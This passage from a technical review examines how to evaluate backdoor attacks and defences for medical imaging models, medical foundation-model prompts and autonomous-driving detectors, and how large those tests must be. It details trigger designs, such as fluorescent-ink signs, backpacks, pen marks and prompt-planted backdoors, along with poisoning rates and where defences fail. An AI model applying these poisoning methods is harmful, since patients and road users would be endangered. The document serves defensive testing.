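A segmentation model labels every pixel, for example as kidney, tumour or background. Abbasi and colleagues warn that defences designed for whole-image classifiers may not work on such models. A backdoor might change only the tumour pixels, which can be a tiny part of the scan, so a filter that averages its evidence over the whole image would detect almost no difference.

Feng and colleagues attacked a model that outlines kidney tumours in CT scans of 210 patients. The backdoor made it label tumour as healthy kidney. They measured attack success as the share of tumour pixels that received the kidney label:

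| Attack | Tumour overlap, clean scans | Tumour overlap, triggered scans | Tumour pixels labelled kidney |
|---|---|---|---|
| BadNets | 52.5% | 34.4% | 59.0% |
| WaNet | 53.1% | 49.8% | 21.7% |
| FIBA | 54.5% | 21.0% | 71.4% |

Overlap is the area shared by the predicted and true tumours, divided by the total area they cover. WaNet's trigger reduced overlap by only about 3 points, so much of the 21.7% is probably ordinary error. The study doesn't report this rate for a clean model, and it tested no defences on this task.

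Counting pixels can hide missed tumours. Suppose a set of scans contains one tumour of 10,000 pixels and nine of 100 pixels each. If the trigger makes the model miss all nine small tumours, the pixel-based ASR is only 8.3%, although the model has missed 90% of the tumours. Backdoor tests in medical imaging should count lesions and patients as well as pixels.

Brosch and Maag (2026), in *RePAIR*, note that most defences tried on segmentation models are adaptations of methods for classifiers. Their own method uses the fact that the network's internal features may still indicate the original class after the output has changed. It looks for pixels where the two disagree and corrects those pixels without retraining the model. They show that

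ASR after ≤ ASR before × [*m* + (1 − *m*) × *u*] + *n*,

where *m* is the share of successfully attacked pixels that the method misses, *u* is the share of located pixels that it fails to correct, and *n* is the share of pixels that it newly assigns to the target class. If ASR is 70%, *m* is 10%, *u* is 20% and *n* is 1%, ASR after the repair is at most 20.6%. Reporting the three shares separately would show which part of a repair failed. For a tumour model, *m* should also be reported by tumour size, because internal features may keep less trace of a small one.

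A backdoor in a segmentation model may also have a legitimate purpose. *StealthMark* (2026) uses one as a watermark that lets a model's owner prove who made it. A hospital should ask its vendor about watermarks before treating an alarm as evidence of an attack.

### BAPLe and BAPLe++

Medical foundation models are large models, pretrained on medical images and text, that hospitals can adapt to many tasks. Several work like CLIP. Hospitals can adapt one with little compute by leaving its encoders unchanged and learning a prompt, which here means a short list of numbers placed in front of each class name.

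*BAPLe* (Hanif, Shamshad and colleagues, 2024) showed that an attacker can plant a backdoor through the prompt alone. In its scenario, a hospital sends some labelled images to a service provider, which returns a backdoored prompt. The trigger is a small patch in the corner plus faint noise over the whole image, with each pixel changed by at most 8 of 255 levels. Training adjusts the noise and the prompt together.

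The BAPLe paper tests its backdoor attack on two models with three chest X-ray datasets, and on two other models with three datasets of microscope images of tissue, using 32 training images per class. On the X-rays, the attack succeeded 96.5% to 100% of the time. On Kather, a tissue dataset with nine classes, poisoning eight of the 288 training images gave a success rate above 90%. The paper calls this a 5% poisoning rate, but 8 of 288 is 2.8%.

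The attack wasn't always well hidden. MedCLIP's accuracy on the MIMIC X-rays was 47.2%, compared with 58.5% for a clean prompt, and a hospital that knew what accuracy to expect would notice the difference.

Hanif and colleagues apparently include target-class images when calculating attack success rate and average the rate over every possible target, so a model unaffected by the trigger would score about 11% on the Kather dataset. The BadNets attack scored 15.1% on Kather against QuiltNet, so it barely worked.

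*BAPLe++* (Khan, Nawaz and colleagues, 2026) repeated the attack on the same models and datasets but excluded target-class images from ASR. It also transferred backdoored prompts and triggers between models. The attack lost less than 10 points when transferred from MedCLIP to BioMedCLIP but much more in the opposite direction. A hospital could therefore import a backdoor by downloading a prompt made for a different model.

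Their defence, DePLe, learns a new prompt from a small set of clean images. The training loss is

error on clean images − distance from the suspect prompt,

where the distance compares the text embeddings that the two prompts produce for each class. This pushes the new prompt away from the suspect one while keeping it accurate. Khan and colleagues compared DePLe with four simple changes to the incoming image. The table averages the results over all 12 combinations of model and dataset.

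| Defence | Clean accuracy | Average ASR | Lowest and highest ASR |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 74.7% | 96.4% | 82.0%, 100% |
| Gaussian blur | 73.6% | 72.0% | 51.8%, 91.4% |
| JPEG compression | 69.4% | 66.2% | 45.3%, 88.4% |
| Feature Squeeze | 73.7% | 81.0% | 52.2%, 97.3% |
| Pixel Deflection | 47.1% | 64.1% | 31.8%, 99.8% |
| DePLe | 76.8% | 39.6% | 5.1%, 66.6% |

DePLe was clearly the best of the five, but its average ASR of 39.6% would exceed any reasonable clinical limit. The image changes are also weak baselines, and the comparison includes no model detector or established repair method.

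The lowest ASR, 5.1%, comes from MedCLIP on COVID-19 X-rays, but the trigger apparently still affected the repaired model, perhaps by pushing scans away from the target class. The older attacks scored close to 50% on this task, which suggests that it has two classes. If so, the repaired model classified about 95% of triggered scans correctly but only 83.3% of clean ones.

Two comparisons would make the results easier to interpret. The first is with the ASR of a clean prompt on triggered images. Khan and colleagues treat this as undefined, but a tester can measure it. The attacker computed the noise to work through the encoders, which never change, so the noise might fool clean prompts too. The second is with a defender who discards the suspect prompt and learns a new one from the same clean images. Khan and colleagues tried this and found that accuracy no longer rose above that of the original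 clean prompt. However, they don't give the new prompt's ASR in their main results, so it is unclear how much DePLe's distance term helps to remove the backdoor.

The DePLe paper leaves adaptive attacks to future work. An attacker who knew about DePLe could compute noise that works with many prompts, so moving away from one prompt wouldn't help.

### Rulers, pen marks and hospital labels

Medical images often contain objects that have nothing to do with the disease. Nikulins and colleagues found rulers, pen marks, date stamps, pieces of cloth and black borders in the ISIC skin images. X-rays often carry letters marking the left or right side, in styles that vary between hospitals. If one hospital treats sicker patients, a model may learn to treat that hospital's lettering as evidence of disease. Such a marker is a natural trojan, and an attacker can also use it as a trigger without adding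 anything unusual to the image.

To build a pen-mark backdoor, Nikulins and colleagues took 335 skin images with pen marks, 294 benign and 41 malignant, and labelled them all malignant. This changed 4.4% of the labels in their set of 6,700 images but, as with FLIP, did not alter any pixels.

The original labels could also teach a model a harmful shortcut. About 88% of the marked images were benign. If a smaller share of the unmarked images were benign, the model could learn that pen marks suggest a benign lesion, and might then miss a melanoma that a doctor had circled.

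A tester can check for both accidental shortcuts and planted backdoors by copying marks from other images onto unmarked lesions, and by covering existing marks. Covering an equal area of plain skin gives a baseline for the second test. If the suspect model and a model trained on trusted labels both respond to the marks, the shortcut probably comes from the data. If only the suspect model responds, that suggests someone planted the behaviour, although differences in the training data could also explain it.

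Maps of the pixels that influenced a prediction are a less reliable check. In the MRI experiment with altered backgrounds, a simple saliency map highlighted the background, but two other methods highlighted different parts of the image.

Markers can also make a repair seem more harmful than it is. If a repair removes a shortcut that works only at one hospital, accuracy will fall on that hospital's test scans, even though the model may have become more reliable elsewhere. Testing on scans from a second hospital helps to distinguish this drop from real damage to the model.

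### A protocol for the hospital

The hospital's earlier claim allowed a repair to reduce accuracy by up to 1 percentage point. That limit is too loose for screening. Suppose a service examines 100,000 scans a year, one per patient, and 500 show disease. One point of accuracy is 1,000 scans, so a repaired model could miss every diseased patient and still meet the limit. The claim should limit the loss of sensitivity instead. The following steps would test it:

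1. **Split by patient and hospital.** Put all of a patient's images in only one of the sets for training, repair, tuning and testing. Keep at least one hospital out of everything except the final test.
2. **Fix the operating point.** A model usually gives each scan a score, and the clinic chooses the score above which it calls a patient back. Choose this threshold before the repair, for example to give 90% sensitivity, and keep it afterwards. A repair can shift all the scores, and choosing a new threshold on the test set would hide the change. If the hospital would recalibrate the model in practice, do so on separate scans and report both results.
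3. **Choose triggers that suit the images.** Include a small patch, a change to the whole image such as FIBA, and a marker that already occurs in the hospital's scans. Confirm that each one still works after the hospital's usual processing.
4. **Measure ASR on diseased patients.** Apply the same triggers to a clean model at the same threshold. If the clinic combines several images, report the result per patient. For example, suppose a tumour is visible in four views and the clinic calls the patient back if any view looks suspicious. A trigger that hides the tumour in 90% of views would hide it in all four for about 66% of patients, if the views were independent.
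5. **Report the sensitivity lost in each subgroup.** Useful groups include age, sex, skin tone, scanner, hospital and lesion size. Do this for repaired clean models as well as repaired backdoored ones.

The screening service shows why subgroups matter. If a repair lowers sensitivity from 90% to 87%, the model misses 15 more of the 500 diseased patients each year, but overall accuracy falls by only 0.015 points if nothing else changes. If all 15 are among 100 diseased patients scanned on an older machine, sensitivity for that group falls from 90% to 75%.

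#### False alarms from a filter

At the same service, an input filter that wrongly flagged 3% of clean scans would flag about 3,000 a year, or 12 per working day. *On Evaluating Neural Network Backdoor Defenses* (2020) tested STRIP at this 3% false-positive rate. Reviewing the flagged scans for five minutes each would take a radiologist 250 hours a year.

An attacker might submit ten triggered scans during the year. In the 2020 tests, which did not use medical images, STRIP missed 22% of triggered images in one attack and all of them in another. With a 22% miss rate, the filter would catch about eight of the ten scans, and only one alarm in about 375 would be real. If the filter missed all ten, every alarm would be false.

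The effect of false positives also depends on which scans the filter flags. At a rate of 3% among diseased patients, it would flag scans from 15 of the 500. If it mistook small lesions for triggers and flagged 10%, that number would rise to 50. Sending those scans to a doctor takes time but shouldn't cause a missed diagnosis. A filter that alters the scans and returns them to the model could remove the lesions from the image.

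### Testing without sharing patients' scans

Privacy rules and contracts often prevent hospitals and vendors from sharing scans. As the COVID-Net study notes, developers may release a model's weights instead of the patient data. This protects patients' privacy but rules out every defence that needs the training data.

An independent tester can send the defence to each hospital, which would run it on its own data and computers under the same restrictions as in TrojAI's sequestered tests. The hospital would return only totals, such as the number of diseased patients missed before and after the repair. Totals can still identify someone if a subgroup contains only two or three patients. Hospitals can combine small groups, but then they may not be able to tell which patients a repair harmed.

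Recovered triggers and images computed from a model might resemble the scans of real patients, so the hospital should also check them before they leave its computers.

Public scans are easier to share but aren't a full substitute. Wei and colleagues found that repairing a model with images from another source reduced its accuracy. Scans from another hospital's machines could have the same effect. Public images may also have been in a foundation model's pretraining data. BioMedCLIP, for instance, was trained on about 15 million published images and captions. If these included test scans, its measured accuracy after a repair could be higher than its accuracy on new patients.

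Joint training also avoids moving scans, because each hospital trains on its own patients' scans and shares only changes to the weights. As a result, nobody can inspect the whole training set. In Sudheer's experiment, the backdoor still worked 87% of the time after 15 further rounds with only honest clients. Evaluators of a jointly trained model should therefore measure ASR again after several clean rounds, since further training by honest hospitals may not remove the backdoor.

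## Testing in autonomous driving

Many traffic-sign tests use pictures cropped to a single sign, which the model only has to name. A driving system starts with a whole camera frame and has to find every sign, vehicle and pedestrian in it. Before braking or steering, it tracks each object from frame to frame and combines the camera's results with those of other sensors, such as lidar, which measures distance with laser pulses. These later steps may correct an error on one image, or the error may lead to a crash.

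Suppose a trigger hides a stop sign in 60% of frames, and the car will stop if it detects the sign in any one of ten frames. If the misses were independent, the car would miss the sign in all ten frames 0.6% of the time. But neighbouring frames show the same sign in the same light, so a trigger that works in one frame will probably work in the next. If all ten frames always gave the same result, the car would miss the sign 60% of the time. The real rate lies between 0.6% and 60%, and it can't be determined from the single-image ASR alone.

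### Measuring attack success on objects and lanes

*BadDet+* (Dunnett, Arablouei and colleagues, 2026) measures attacks on object detectors by putting the trigger on one object at a time and checking which predicted boxes match that object. The first two rows of the table follow its definitions.

| Attack | What counts as a success | Clean-model baseline |
|---|---|---|
| Vanished object | No box of the true class matches the object | Triggered objects that a clean model misses |
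| Changed label | A box of the target class matches the object | Triggered objects that a clean model gives the target class |
| Invented object | A box of the target class appears where no such object exists | Boxes that a clean model invents in the same places |
| Shifted lane | The predicted lane lies close to the attacker's false position | Lane points that a clean model puts there |

A detector's boxes rarely fit exactly, so the tester has to decide how much overlap with the true box counts as a match. Overlap is the area the two boxes share divided by the total area they cover, and the usual threshold is 0.5. Suppose a tester puts a trigger on 100 pedestrians. The detector returns no box for 70 of them, a box around only the upper body for 20 (overlap 0.55) and a good box for 10 (overlap 0.9). At a threshold of 0.5, only the 70 pedestrians without a box count as missed, so the attack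 success rate (ASR) is 70%. At 0.6, the 20 partial boxes no longer match and ASR is 90%. A car would probably brake for those 20 people, so ASR at the lower threshold is a better measure of the danger.

When an attack changes an object's label, a stricter overlap threshold lowers the attack success rate (ASR), because the box with the attacker's label must also match. In the BadDet+ tests, ASR for these attacks was stable up to a threshold of 0.8 and then fell.

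A detector can also return two boxes for one object. If a car's detector labels a sign both "stop" and "speed limit", the car may still stop. On COCO, a set of everyday photographs, the older BadDet attack had an ASR of 99.45% against the FCOS detector, but FCOS still found the true class of 75.94% of the triggered objects. Dunnett and colleagues call this second figure the true detection rate. Their own attack, BadDet+, which also changes the training loss, had about the same ASR and cut the true detection rate to 2.78%.

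Some studies report mean average precision (mAP) on triggered images instead of ASR. mAP falls when objects vanish, but also when boxes are duplicated or badly placed. The UBA attack cut FCOS's mAP to 4.89 out of 100, although only 28.65% of the triggered objects vanished.

When a defence damages a detector, the effect on the attack success rate (ASR) depends on the attack's goal. A detector that returns no boxes has an ASR of 0% for attacks that change labels and 100% for attacks that make objects vanish. Testers should therefore also count how many trigger-free objects the defended model misses.

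### Three levels of test

**Single images** are cheap and allow thousands of trials, but they test only the detector.

**Recorded drives** also test tracking and sensor fusion. The tester has to add the trigger consistently to every frame and every sensor that would detect it. The recording can't respond to the car's decisions, so if the system brakes, the next frame still shows what the original car encountered. Recordings contain few difficult moments. *Safety2Drive* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2025) notes that 75% of the validation data in nuScenes, a widely used driving dataset, is straight driving without interaction.

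**Closed-loop tests** use a simulator or a test track, where the car's actions determine what happens next. Evaluators can then measure missed stops, collisions or lane departures.

*Safety2Drive* provides 70 test items for the CARLA simulator, based on driving standards and regulations. It tests a backdoor attack, but no defences, on eight of these items, such as a pedestrian stepping out or a car cutting in, with ten variations of each. The researchers poisoned 30% of the training data so that a camera detector, YOLOv5, would detect objects that weren't there. Its average precision for cars fell from 0.809 to 0.517. The drop was smallest when a car cut in (0.782 to 0.772) and largest with a stationary obstacle (0.736 to 0.160).

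This was still a test of the detector, even though it ran in a driving simulator. Average precision doesn't reveal how many cars the detector invented or whether a vehicle would have braked for them. The researchers did let four complete driving systems drive the same eight items, but without a backdoor. They scored each drive as

share of the route completed × 1 / (1 + penalties),

where hitting a pedestrian adds a penalty of 1 and running a stop sign adds 0.25. A car that finishes the route but runs one stop sign scores 80 out of 100. Two of the systems completed only 2% of the pedestrian route and received no penalties, because a car that barely moves hits nobody. A backdoor test should therefore count collisions, missed stops and needless stops separately.

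The carmaker's earlier claim was about the model reading stop signs as speed-limit signs. At this level, it would be about the car missing stops. The tester would run each scenario with and without the trigger, using both the model trained on audited labels and one trained on correct labels, and keep everything else the same.

### Tests with real objects

Three studies from 2025 went beyond edited images and photographed real triggers.

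In *Towards Stealthy and Effective Backdoor Attacks on Lane Detection*, Liao, Cao and colleagues (2025) poisoned 10% of the training images for four lane detectors, using a traffic cone or a patch of mud on the road as the trigger. In the main version of the attack, the trigger shifts every detected lane 60 pixels to the side. The attack success rate (ASR) is apparently the share of lane points within 20 pixels of the false position. A point that moved only 35 pixels would therefore count as a failed attack, although it could still lead the car out of its lane. Testers should also report the average shift in metres.

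On edited images of city streets with the mud trigger, ASR was 68% to 77%. For the LaneATT detector, ASR and accuracy on clean images were both about 74%, so the backdoor produced false lanes about as reliably as the model detected real ones. ASR was 57% on 100 photographs of cones taken for the study in four closed-road settings, by day and night, and 62% on 50 photographs of mud.

*FIGhost* (Yuan, Xu and colleagues, 2025) used a trigger drawn on traffic signs in fluorescent ink, which is invisible until ultraviolet light falls on it. It attacked two object detectors and two vision-language models, which give text answers to questions about images. The trigger could hide a sign, make a blank sign look real or change a sign's meaning. In 104 photographs taken from 5 metres, the attack success rate (ASR) was between 94% and 100% for every model and attack goal.

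In *Natural Occlusion-Based Backdoor Attacks*, Li, Wu and colleagues (2025) made detectors miss pedestrians who were partly covered by a backpack. They poisoned 5% of the pedestrians in two street datasets, KITTI and CityPersons. On edited images, the average attack success rate (ASR) for two detectors was 75.1% on KITTI and 97.1% on CityPersons. They also photographed a person with a real backpack, indoors and outdoors, but reported neither the number of photographs nor an ASR for them.

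Covering pedestrians with a backpack lowered average precision on KITTI from 42.5 to 32.6 for a clean detector and from 42.2 to 13.0 for the backdoored one, so about a third of the backdoored detector's drop would have happened without the backdoor. The study doesn't give an attack success rate for the clean detector.

The backpack results also seem to conflict with the BadDet+ experiments, in which poisoned data alone rarely made objects vanish reliably. In those experiments, an attack that only deleted the boxes of triggered objects had an ASR of 39.7% on COCO against Faster R-CNN, a detector that both studies used. Trigger size may explain the difference. The backpack covered 15% to 25% of each pedestrian's box, while the BadDet+ trigger covered at most 1% of the object's box. A contractor who can change only labels would also need triggers that already appear in the carmaker's images,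 so the carmaker's panel should include common objects such as backpacks and cones.

### Distance, angle, light and weather

Triggers usually work less well on real objects than on edited images. When Dunnett and colleagues trained Faster R-CNN on edited images of traffic signs, the BadDet+ attack hid 94.9% of signs in edited test images but only 62.0% in photographs of real signs with the trigger. For DINO, a transformer-based detector, the rate fell from 97.8% to 85.2%.

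The fluorescent trigger succeeded much less often when the camera was more than 20 metres from the sign. Yuan and colleagues argue that this hardly matters because cars act on signs at close range. But a car at 50 km/h covers 20 metres in 1.4 seconds and may already have read the sign correctly from further away. Its response then depends on how the tracker handles the conflicting readings, which can't be tested with still photographs.

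The backpack attack worked when the person turned by up to 60° but failed at 90°. A car's camera usually has a side view of someone crossing the road, so the attack may fail in one of the most dangerous situations. The tester should check this with people who are crossing.

As the light on the sign rose from 1,000 to 3,000 lux, the fluorescent trigger's ASR fell from 96% to 84% for one vision-language model and from 100% to 88% for Faster R-CNN. The study also reports an ASR of 91% to 96% in sunny weather. Full daylight is usually above 10,000 lux, so this result is hard to reconcile with the trend unless the signs were in shade. For the lane attack, darkness lowered the mud trigger's ASR on LaneATT from 74.5% to 67.4%. Darkness also makes clean lane detection worse, so each lighting condition needs its own baseline.

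Liao and colleagues added simulated rain, blur and obstructions to their cone photographs. The attack success rate fell from 57% to between 45% and 49%, which they describe as a slight drop. Simulated rain doesn't reproduce a wet road or water on the lens, so it can't replace tests in real rain.

A large set of photographs can provide less evidence than its size suggests. A hundred photographs from four settings show the same few roads and cones, and all the main photographs of the fluorescent trigger were taken at the same distance and light level. Testers should report the number of places, days and physical copies of the trigger, as well as the number of photographs.

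### How the defences did

The table shows the main defences tried in the three studies. All these results come from defences that researchers first developed for image classifiers.

| Attack and model | Defence | ASR before | ASR after | Performance on clean images |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mud, LaneATT | Fine-tuning | 74.2% | 63.7% | Not reported |
| Mud, LaneATT | Pruning 400 of 512 neurons | 74.2% | 15.9% | Accuracy fell from 74.2% to 21.2% |
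| Fluorescent ink, Faster R-CNN | JPEG compression | 100% | 100% | Not reported |
| Fluorescent ink, Faster R-CNN | STRIP | 100% | 98.1% | Not reported |
| Backpack, Faster R-CNN | Fine-tuning | 66.7% | 62.2% | Average precision fell from 42.2 to 31.6 |
| Backpack, RetinaNet | Fine-tuning | 83.5% | 33.3% | Average precision rose from 34.1 to 36.1 |
| Backpack, RetinaNet | Adding noise to each image | 83.5% | 76.2% | Average precision fell from 34.1 to 16.9 |

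Fine-tuning RetinaNet was the only defence that substantially reduced the attack's success without making the model worse, but a third of the triggered pedestrians still went undetected. Noise halved the detector's average precision, so it probably caused some of the missed detections counted in the 76.2% attack success rate.

Liao and colleagues also asked a vision-language model to look for anything unusual in 100 poisoned images. It flagged 6% of those with cones and 3% of those with mud. Cones are common on roads, so a defence that looks for strange objects is likely to miss them.

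#### Defences made for object detectors

*Backdoor Mitigation in Object Detection via Adversarial Fine-Tuning* (Dunnett, Arablouei and colleagues, 2026) presents a way to repair a detector without knowing whether the backdoor hides objects or changes their labels. The method picks one object in a clean image and computes a small change that makes the detector either miss or mislabel it, favouring whichever is easier. It then trains the detector to recognise the altered object correctly. A backdoor makes some errors unusually easy to cause, so the computed changes should exploit the same weakness as the trigger.

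With 100 clean images of traffic scenes, the median attack success rate was 3.7%, compared with 65.3% for the best of four older methods. The repaired detectors correctly classified 86.1% of triggered signs. The method reduced the detectors' mAP on clean images by at most about a tenth.

The median combines two kinds of attack with very different results. On traffic signs, the median ASR was 1.4% for attacks that change an object's label and 25.1% for attacks that make the detector miss the object. On Pascal VOC, a set of everyday photographs, the figures were 12.6% and 37.9%. A tester should report the two kinds separately, because missing a pedestrian is usually more dangerous than mislabelling one. The method also doesn't cover attacks that make the detector report objects that aren't there.

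Model detectors also have gaps. ODSCAN, which did well in TrojAI's object-detection rounds, looks for a trigger that turns one particular class into another. *Detecting Backdoors in Object Detection via Pre-NMS Prediction Distribution Shift* (2026) notes that ODSCAN fails when the attack has no such pair. Another detector, MIA, works only on models that first propose regions and then classify them. The same paper describes an attack, Detector Collapse, that can hide, mislabel and invent objects across a whole scene at once, so a test panel should include at least one attack of this kind.

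### How much delay a filter may add

Filters for object detectors often run the model many times on each image. TRACE, for example, alters the background and flags objects whose confidence scores barely change. According to Dunnett and colleagues, it needs separate searches for hidden and mislabelled objects, and running both on every image would take too much computation to be practical.

Suppose a detector takes 20 milliseconds per image and a filter needs 20 extra runs of the detector, one after another, which adds 0.4 seconds. At 50 km/h, or 13.9 metres per second, the car travels 5.6 metres in that time. If the car brakes at 7 metres per second squared and would have stopped just short of a pedestrian without the filter, it would hit the person at about 32 km/h with it.

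If the car's designers can spare one metre, the filter may add at most 72 milliseconds of delay at 50 km/h, or 36 milliseconds at 100 km/h. Testers should measure the delay on the car's own computer with its other programs running.

A filter can avoid the delay by running alongside the detector and raising an alarm later. The car then acts on unchecked results until the alarm arrives, so a closed-loop test should include that interval. The test should also specify what the car does after an alarm, since braking hard on a motorway after a false alarm is dangerous.

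### Whether a second sensor stops the fault

None of the four driving studies tested a backdoor in a car that combines several sensors. Whether a second sensor would help depends partly on how the car combines them. Suppose a backdoor makes the camera's detector miss a pedestrian that the lidar still detects. A car that brakes when either sensor reports an obstacle will stop, but a car that requires both to agree will not. If the backdoor instead makes the camera's detector report an obstacle that isn't there, the first car will brake unnecessarily and the second will drive on. Testers should therefore try both kinds of attack on the same fusion rule.

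A second sensor helps less with signs and lanes. Lidar can detect a sign's shape and position but generally can't read the speed limit on it, and it may miss worn lane markings. A stored map could provide the speed limit and lane positions, if it is up to date and the system gives it priority over the camera.

Redundancy also depends on the sensors failing independently. Researchers have planted backdoors in lidar models too, and a contractor who labels both the camera and lidar data could poison both. If one network combines the raw data from all the sensors, it may learn from poisoned examples to ignore the lidar whenever the trigger appears.

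Some triggers affect every sensor because they are real events on the road. In *Temporal Logic-Based Multi-Vehicle Backdoor Attacks against Offline RL Agents* (2025), the trigger is a particular pattern of movement by other vehicles, which makes the driving model respond dangerously. The researchers demonstrated the attack on five driving agents trained on recorded driving. Cameras and lidar both record the movement correctly, so comparing them wouldn't reveal a fault.

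### Models that go straight from images to driving

Older driving systems have separate modules for perception, prediction and planning, so a tester can check each one's output. Newer systems often combine these tasks in one model. *Multimodal Backdoor Attack on VLMs for Autonomous Driving* (2026), which uses graffiti and a change of language as triggers, explains that modular systems confine risks to individual modules, while vision-language models process sensor data and control decisions together. A combined model may not output a list of detected objects to compare with the ground truth, so the tester has to measure how the vehicle drives.

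A correct description of the scene doesn't guarantee safe driving either. *BadDreamer* (2026) attacks a video world model, which predicts what the road ahead will look like. The attacker poisons a small share of the videos used to fine-tune it but changes none of the driving instructions. When the trigger is present, the model predicts a clear road, and the separate planning module then fails to steer away from danger. The paper assumes the developer mainly checks the quality of predictions and driving on clean scenes.

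For driving models, the attack success rate (ASR) could be the share of triggered scenes in which the car fails to brake or steer away, counting only scenes in which it brakes or steers away when the trigger is absent. A clean model tested on the same scenes gives the baseline. The tester could first compare planned paths on recorded drives, then run the scenes with the largest differences in closed loop, where a late correction might still prevent a crash.

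## Deciding how many tests to run and what they cost

A detector that catches all ten backdoored models in a test could still miss a quarter of such models in use. If its true miss rate is *m*, the chance that it catches *n* models in a row is (1 − *m*)ⁿ. With a miss rate of 26%, the chance of ten catches in a row is 0.74¹⁰, or about 5%. A higher miss rate would make that result less likely, so 26% is the 95% upper confidence limit on the miss rate. Abad and colleagues poisoned ten models for their comparison of detectors, so even a perfect score would have left an upper limit of 26%.

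Showing a miss rate below 1% takes 299 catches without a miss, because 299 is the smallest *n* for which 0.99ⁿ is below 5%. Each miss raises the number needed:

| Miss rate to rule out | Models needed with no misses | With one miss | With two misses |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% or more | 29 | 46 | 61 |
| 5% or more | 59 | 93 | 124 |
| 1% or more | 299 | 473 | 628 |

TrojAI's largest image test sets had 288 models, about half of them backdoored. If a detector caught all of 144 backdoored models, the 95% upper confidence limit on its miss rate would be 2.1%. Catching every backdoored model in the holdout set as well would lower the limit to just over 1%.

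The same numbers apply to repairs and to false alarms, which are tested on clean models instead of backdoored ones. If the hospital's tester repairs 59 models and all of them meet the claimed limits, the tester can be 95% confident that fewer than 5% of such repairs would exceed those limits.

The tester has to fix the number of models in advance. If a tester plans to use 299 models but extends the test to 473 after seeing one miss, a detector with a true miss rate of 1% would pass 7.6% of the time instead of 5%. Stopping early because the detector can no longer pass doesn't increase its chance of passing, and it saves money.

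Many papers calculate uncertainty with a simpler formula,

*p* ± 1.96 × √(*p*(1 − *p*)/*n*),

where *p* is the share of correct verdicts. *Backdoor Attack Detection in Computer Vision by Applying Matrix Factorization* (2022) uses it and correctly takes *n* to be the number of models. But for nine catches out of ten, the formula gives a range of 71% to 109%, and for ten out of ten it gives 100% with no uncertainty. *Position* (2025), a paper on evaluating language models, describes this failure and tests alternatives designed for yes/no results, including the Wilson interval. The Wilson interval was also among the two best methods for simulated yes/no data in *How to Run Statistics over LLM Judges and Trust the Results* (2026). For ten catches out of ten, it allows a miss rate of up to 28%.

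A small test can show that a detector beats guessing, but little more. Berta and colleagues calculated that 19 correct verdicts out of 28 are just enough to rule out guessing at the usual 5% level. Their detector scored 0.86 on CIFAR-10, on a scale where 0 is guessing and 1 is perfect, but this shows only that its true score is probably above 0.58. In their test with adaptive attacks, enlarging the pool that sets the detector's threshold from 28 to 180 models raised the score only from 0.68 to 0.72. For a detector like theirs, extra models are more useful for measuring its errors than for calibrating it.

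### Thousands of images, one model

Suppose a tester repairs one backdoored model and tries 9,000 triggered images on it. If 2% of them are classified as the target class, the tester knows that model's ASR to within about 0.3 points. But the hospital wants to know how well the repair would work on its own model, and the tester has tried it on only one other. A second model, trained from different random weights, might still have an ASR of 60% after the same repair.

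Statisticians estimate the effect of such grouping with the formula

effective sample size = *km* / (1 + (*m* − 1)ρ),

where *k* is the number of models, *m* is the number of images per model and ρ is the share of the variation that comes from differences between models. With ten models, 9,000 images each and ρ = 0.5, the 90,000 results are worth about 20 independent ones. More images per model would barely help, but doubling the number of models would double the effective sample.

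The simplest solution is to calculate one result per model and compute the interval from those results. Standard corrections for grouping are not enough in small tests. In *Position*'s experiments, normal-approximation intervals were unreliable on small grouped datasets even with such a correction.

Fifty copies of one public encoder, all fine-tuned with the same trigger, are near-duplicates, so they provide less evidence than fifty models with different origins and triggers.

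### Limits that hold only for the attacks sampled

The upper limits above assume that the tester draws models at random from the population the claim covers. Catching 299 models with BadNets backdoors is no evidence that a detector would catch Narcissus. A tester can define the population by listing the attacks, trigger sizes, poisoning rates and networks it includes, then choose each model's settings at random from that list.

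An attacker who knows the detector's weakness will use the attack it handles worst, so the tester should report an upper limit on the miss rate for each attack. If the 299 models cover ten attacks equally, each attack has about 30 models. A perfect score then gives an upper limit of 1% for the mixture but almost 10% for any single attack.

Testing more models cannot extend the result to unknown attacks, because every detector relies on assumptions about the attack or the data. *On the (In)feasibility of ML Backdoor Detection as an Hypothesis Testing Problem* (2024) reaches the same conclusion about detectors.

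The number of models needed to estimate a detector's average miss rate depends little on how many configurations are possible. Reese and colleagues estimated that the settings in TrojAI's February 2021 image round allowed about 900 million different models, of which they analysed about 300. A random sample of 300 models gives almost as good an estimate of the average miss rate for 900 million models as for 9,000. But 300 models are far too few to find the rare combinations of settings that defeat a detector.

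### How many alarms are correct

As the earlier example with one correct alarm in thirteen showed, even a useful detector gives mostly false alarms when few models are backdoored. The share of correct alarms is

*bt* / (*bt* + (1 − *b*)*f*),

where *b* is the share of models with a backdoor, *t* is the true positive rate and *f* is the false positive rate. For a detector that flags 90% of backdoored models and 5% of clean ones, this share depends heavily on *b*:

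| Models with a backdoor | Alarms that are correct |
|---|---|
| 50%, as in TrojAI | 95% |
| 10% | 67% |
| 1% | 15% |
| 0.1% | 2% |

Nobody knows what share of models are backdoored, so a tester should report results for several plausible values. A pass is more informative than an alarm here. When 1% of models are backdoored, only about one in 940 of the models that pass has a backdoor.

For half of the alarms to be correct at that base rate, the false positive rate would have to fall to about 0.9%. Showing that it is below this level would require testing about 330 clean models and getting no false alarms. Most published tests use far fewer clean models.

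A second detector can check the flagged models. If it had the same error rates as the first and made its mistakes independently, about 77% of the models flagged by both would be backdoored, but requiring both flags would catch only 81% of backdoored models. In practice, a natural trojan could fool both. Reese and colleagues found that combining detectors improved results on TrojAI's test models, but the benefit on the holdout models varied. Combinations of detectors from different teams did better than those from a single team.

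### What a full test costs

Reese and colleagues needed 5 to 10 hours on an A100, a data-centre graphics processor, to train each of their simpler image models. At that rate, one A100 would take four to eight months to train 299 backdoored and 299 clean models. Running the detector can take longer. If trigger inversion takes 17 hours for a model with 1,000 classes, as in the earlier example, scanning all 598 models would take about 14 months.

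The budget also has to cover models that are never used. TrojAI's February 2023 object-detection round used 486 models and had 1,119 left over, some because they were spares and others because they were not accurate enough.

Comparing many defences multiplies the work. Three datasets, four architectures, five attacks, four poisoning rates and 15 defences make

3 × 4 × 5 × 4 × 15 = 3,600 runs

before any repetition. These are roughly the numbers in the comparison by Abad and colleagues. Their 2,798 successful runs took more than 170 days of computing, or about an hour and a half each. At that average, ten repetitions of all 3,600 runs would take one graphics processor about six years. The study used up the yearly allowance of two accounts on the Dutch national supercomputer, with about a fifth of it going on preparation and errors.

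Defences that act after training can all use the same 240 backdoored models, however many defences are tested. Sharing models this way reduces the amount of training needed and has almost no drawback. Safe-training methods can't share models, because each one has to train its own in every setting.

### A cheaper plan

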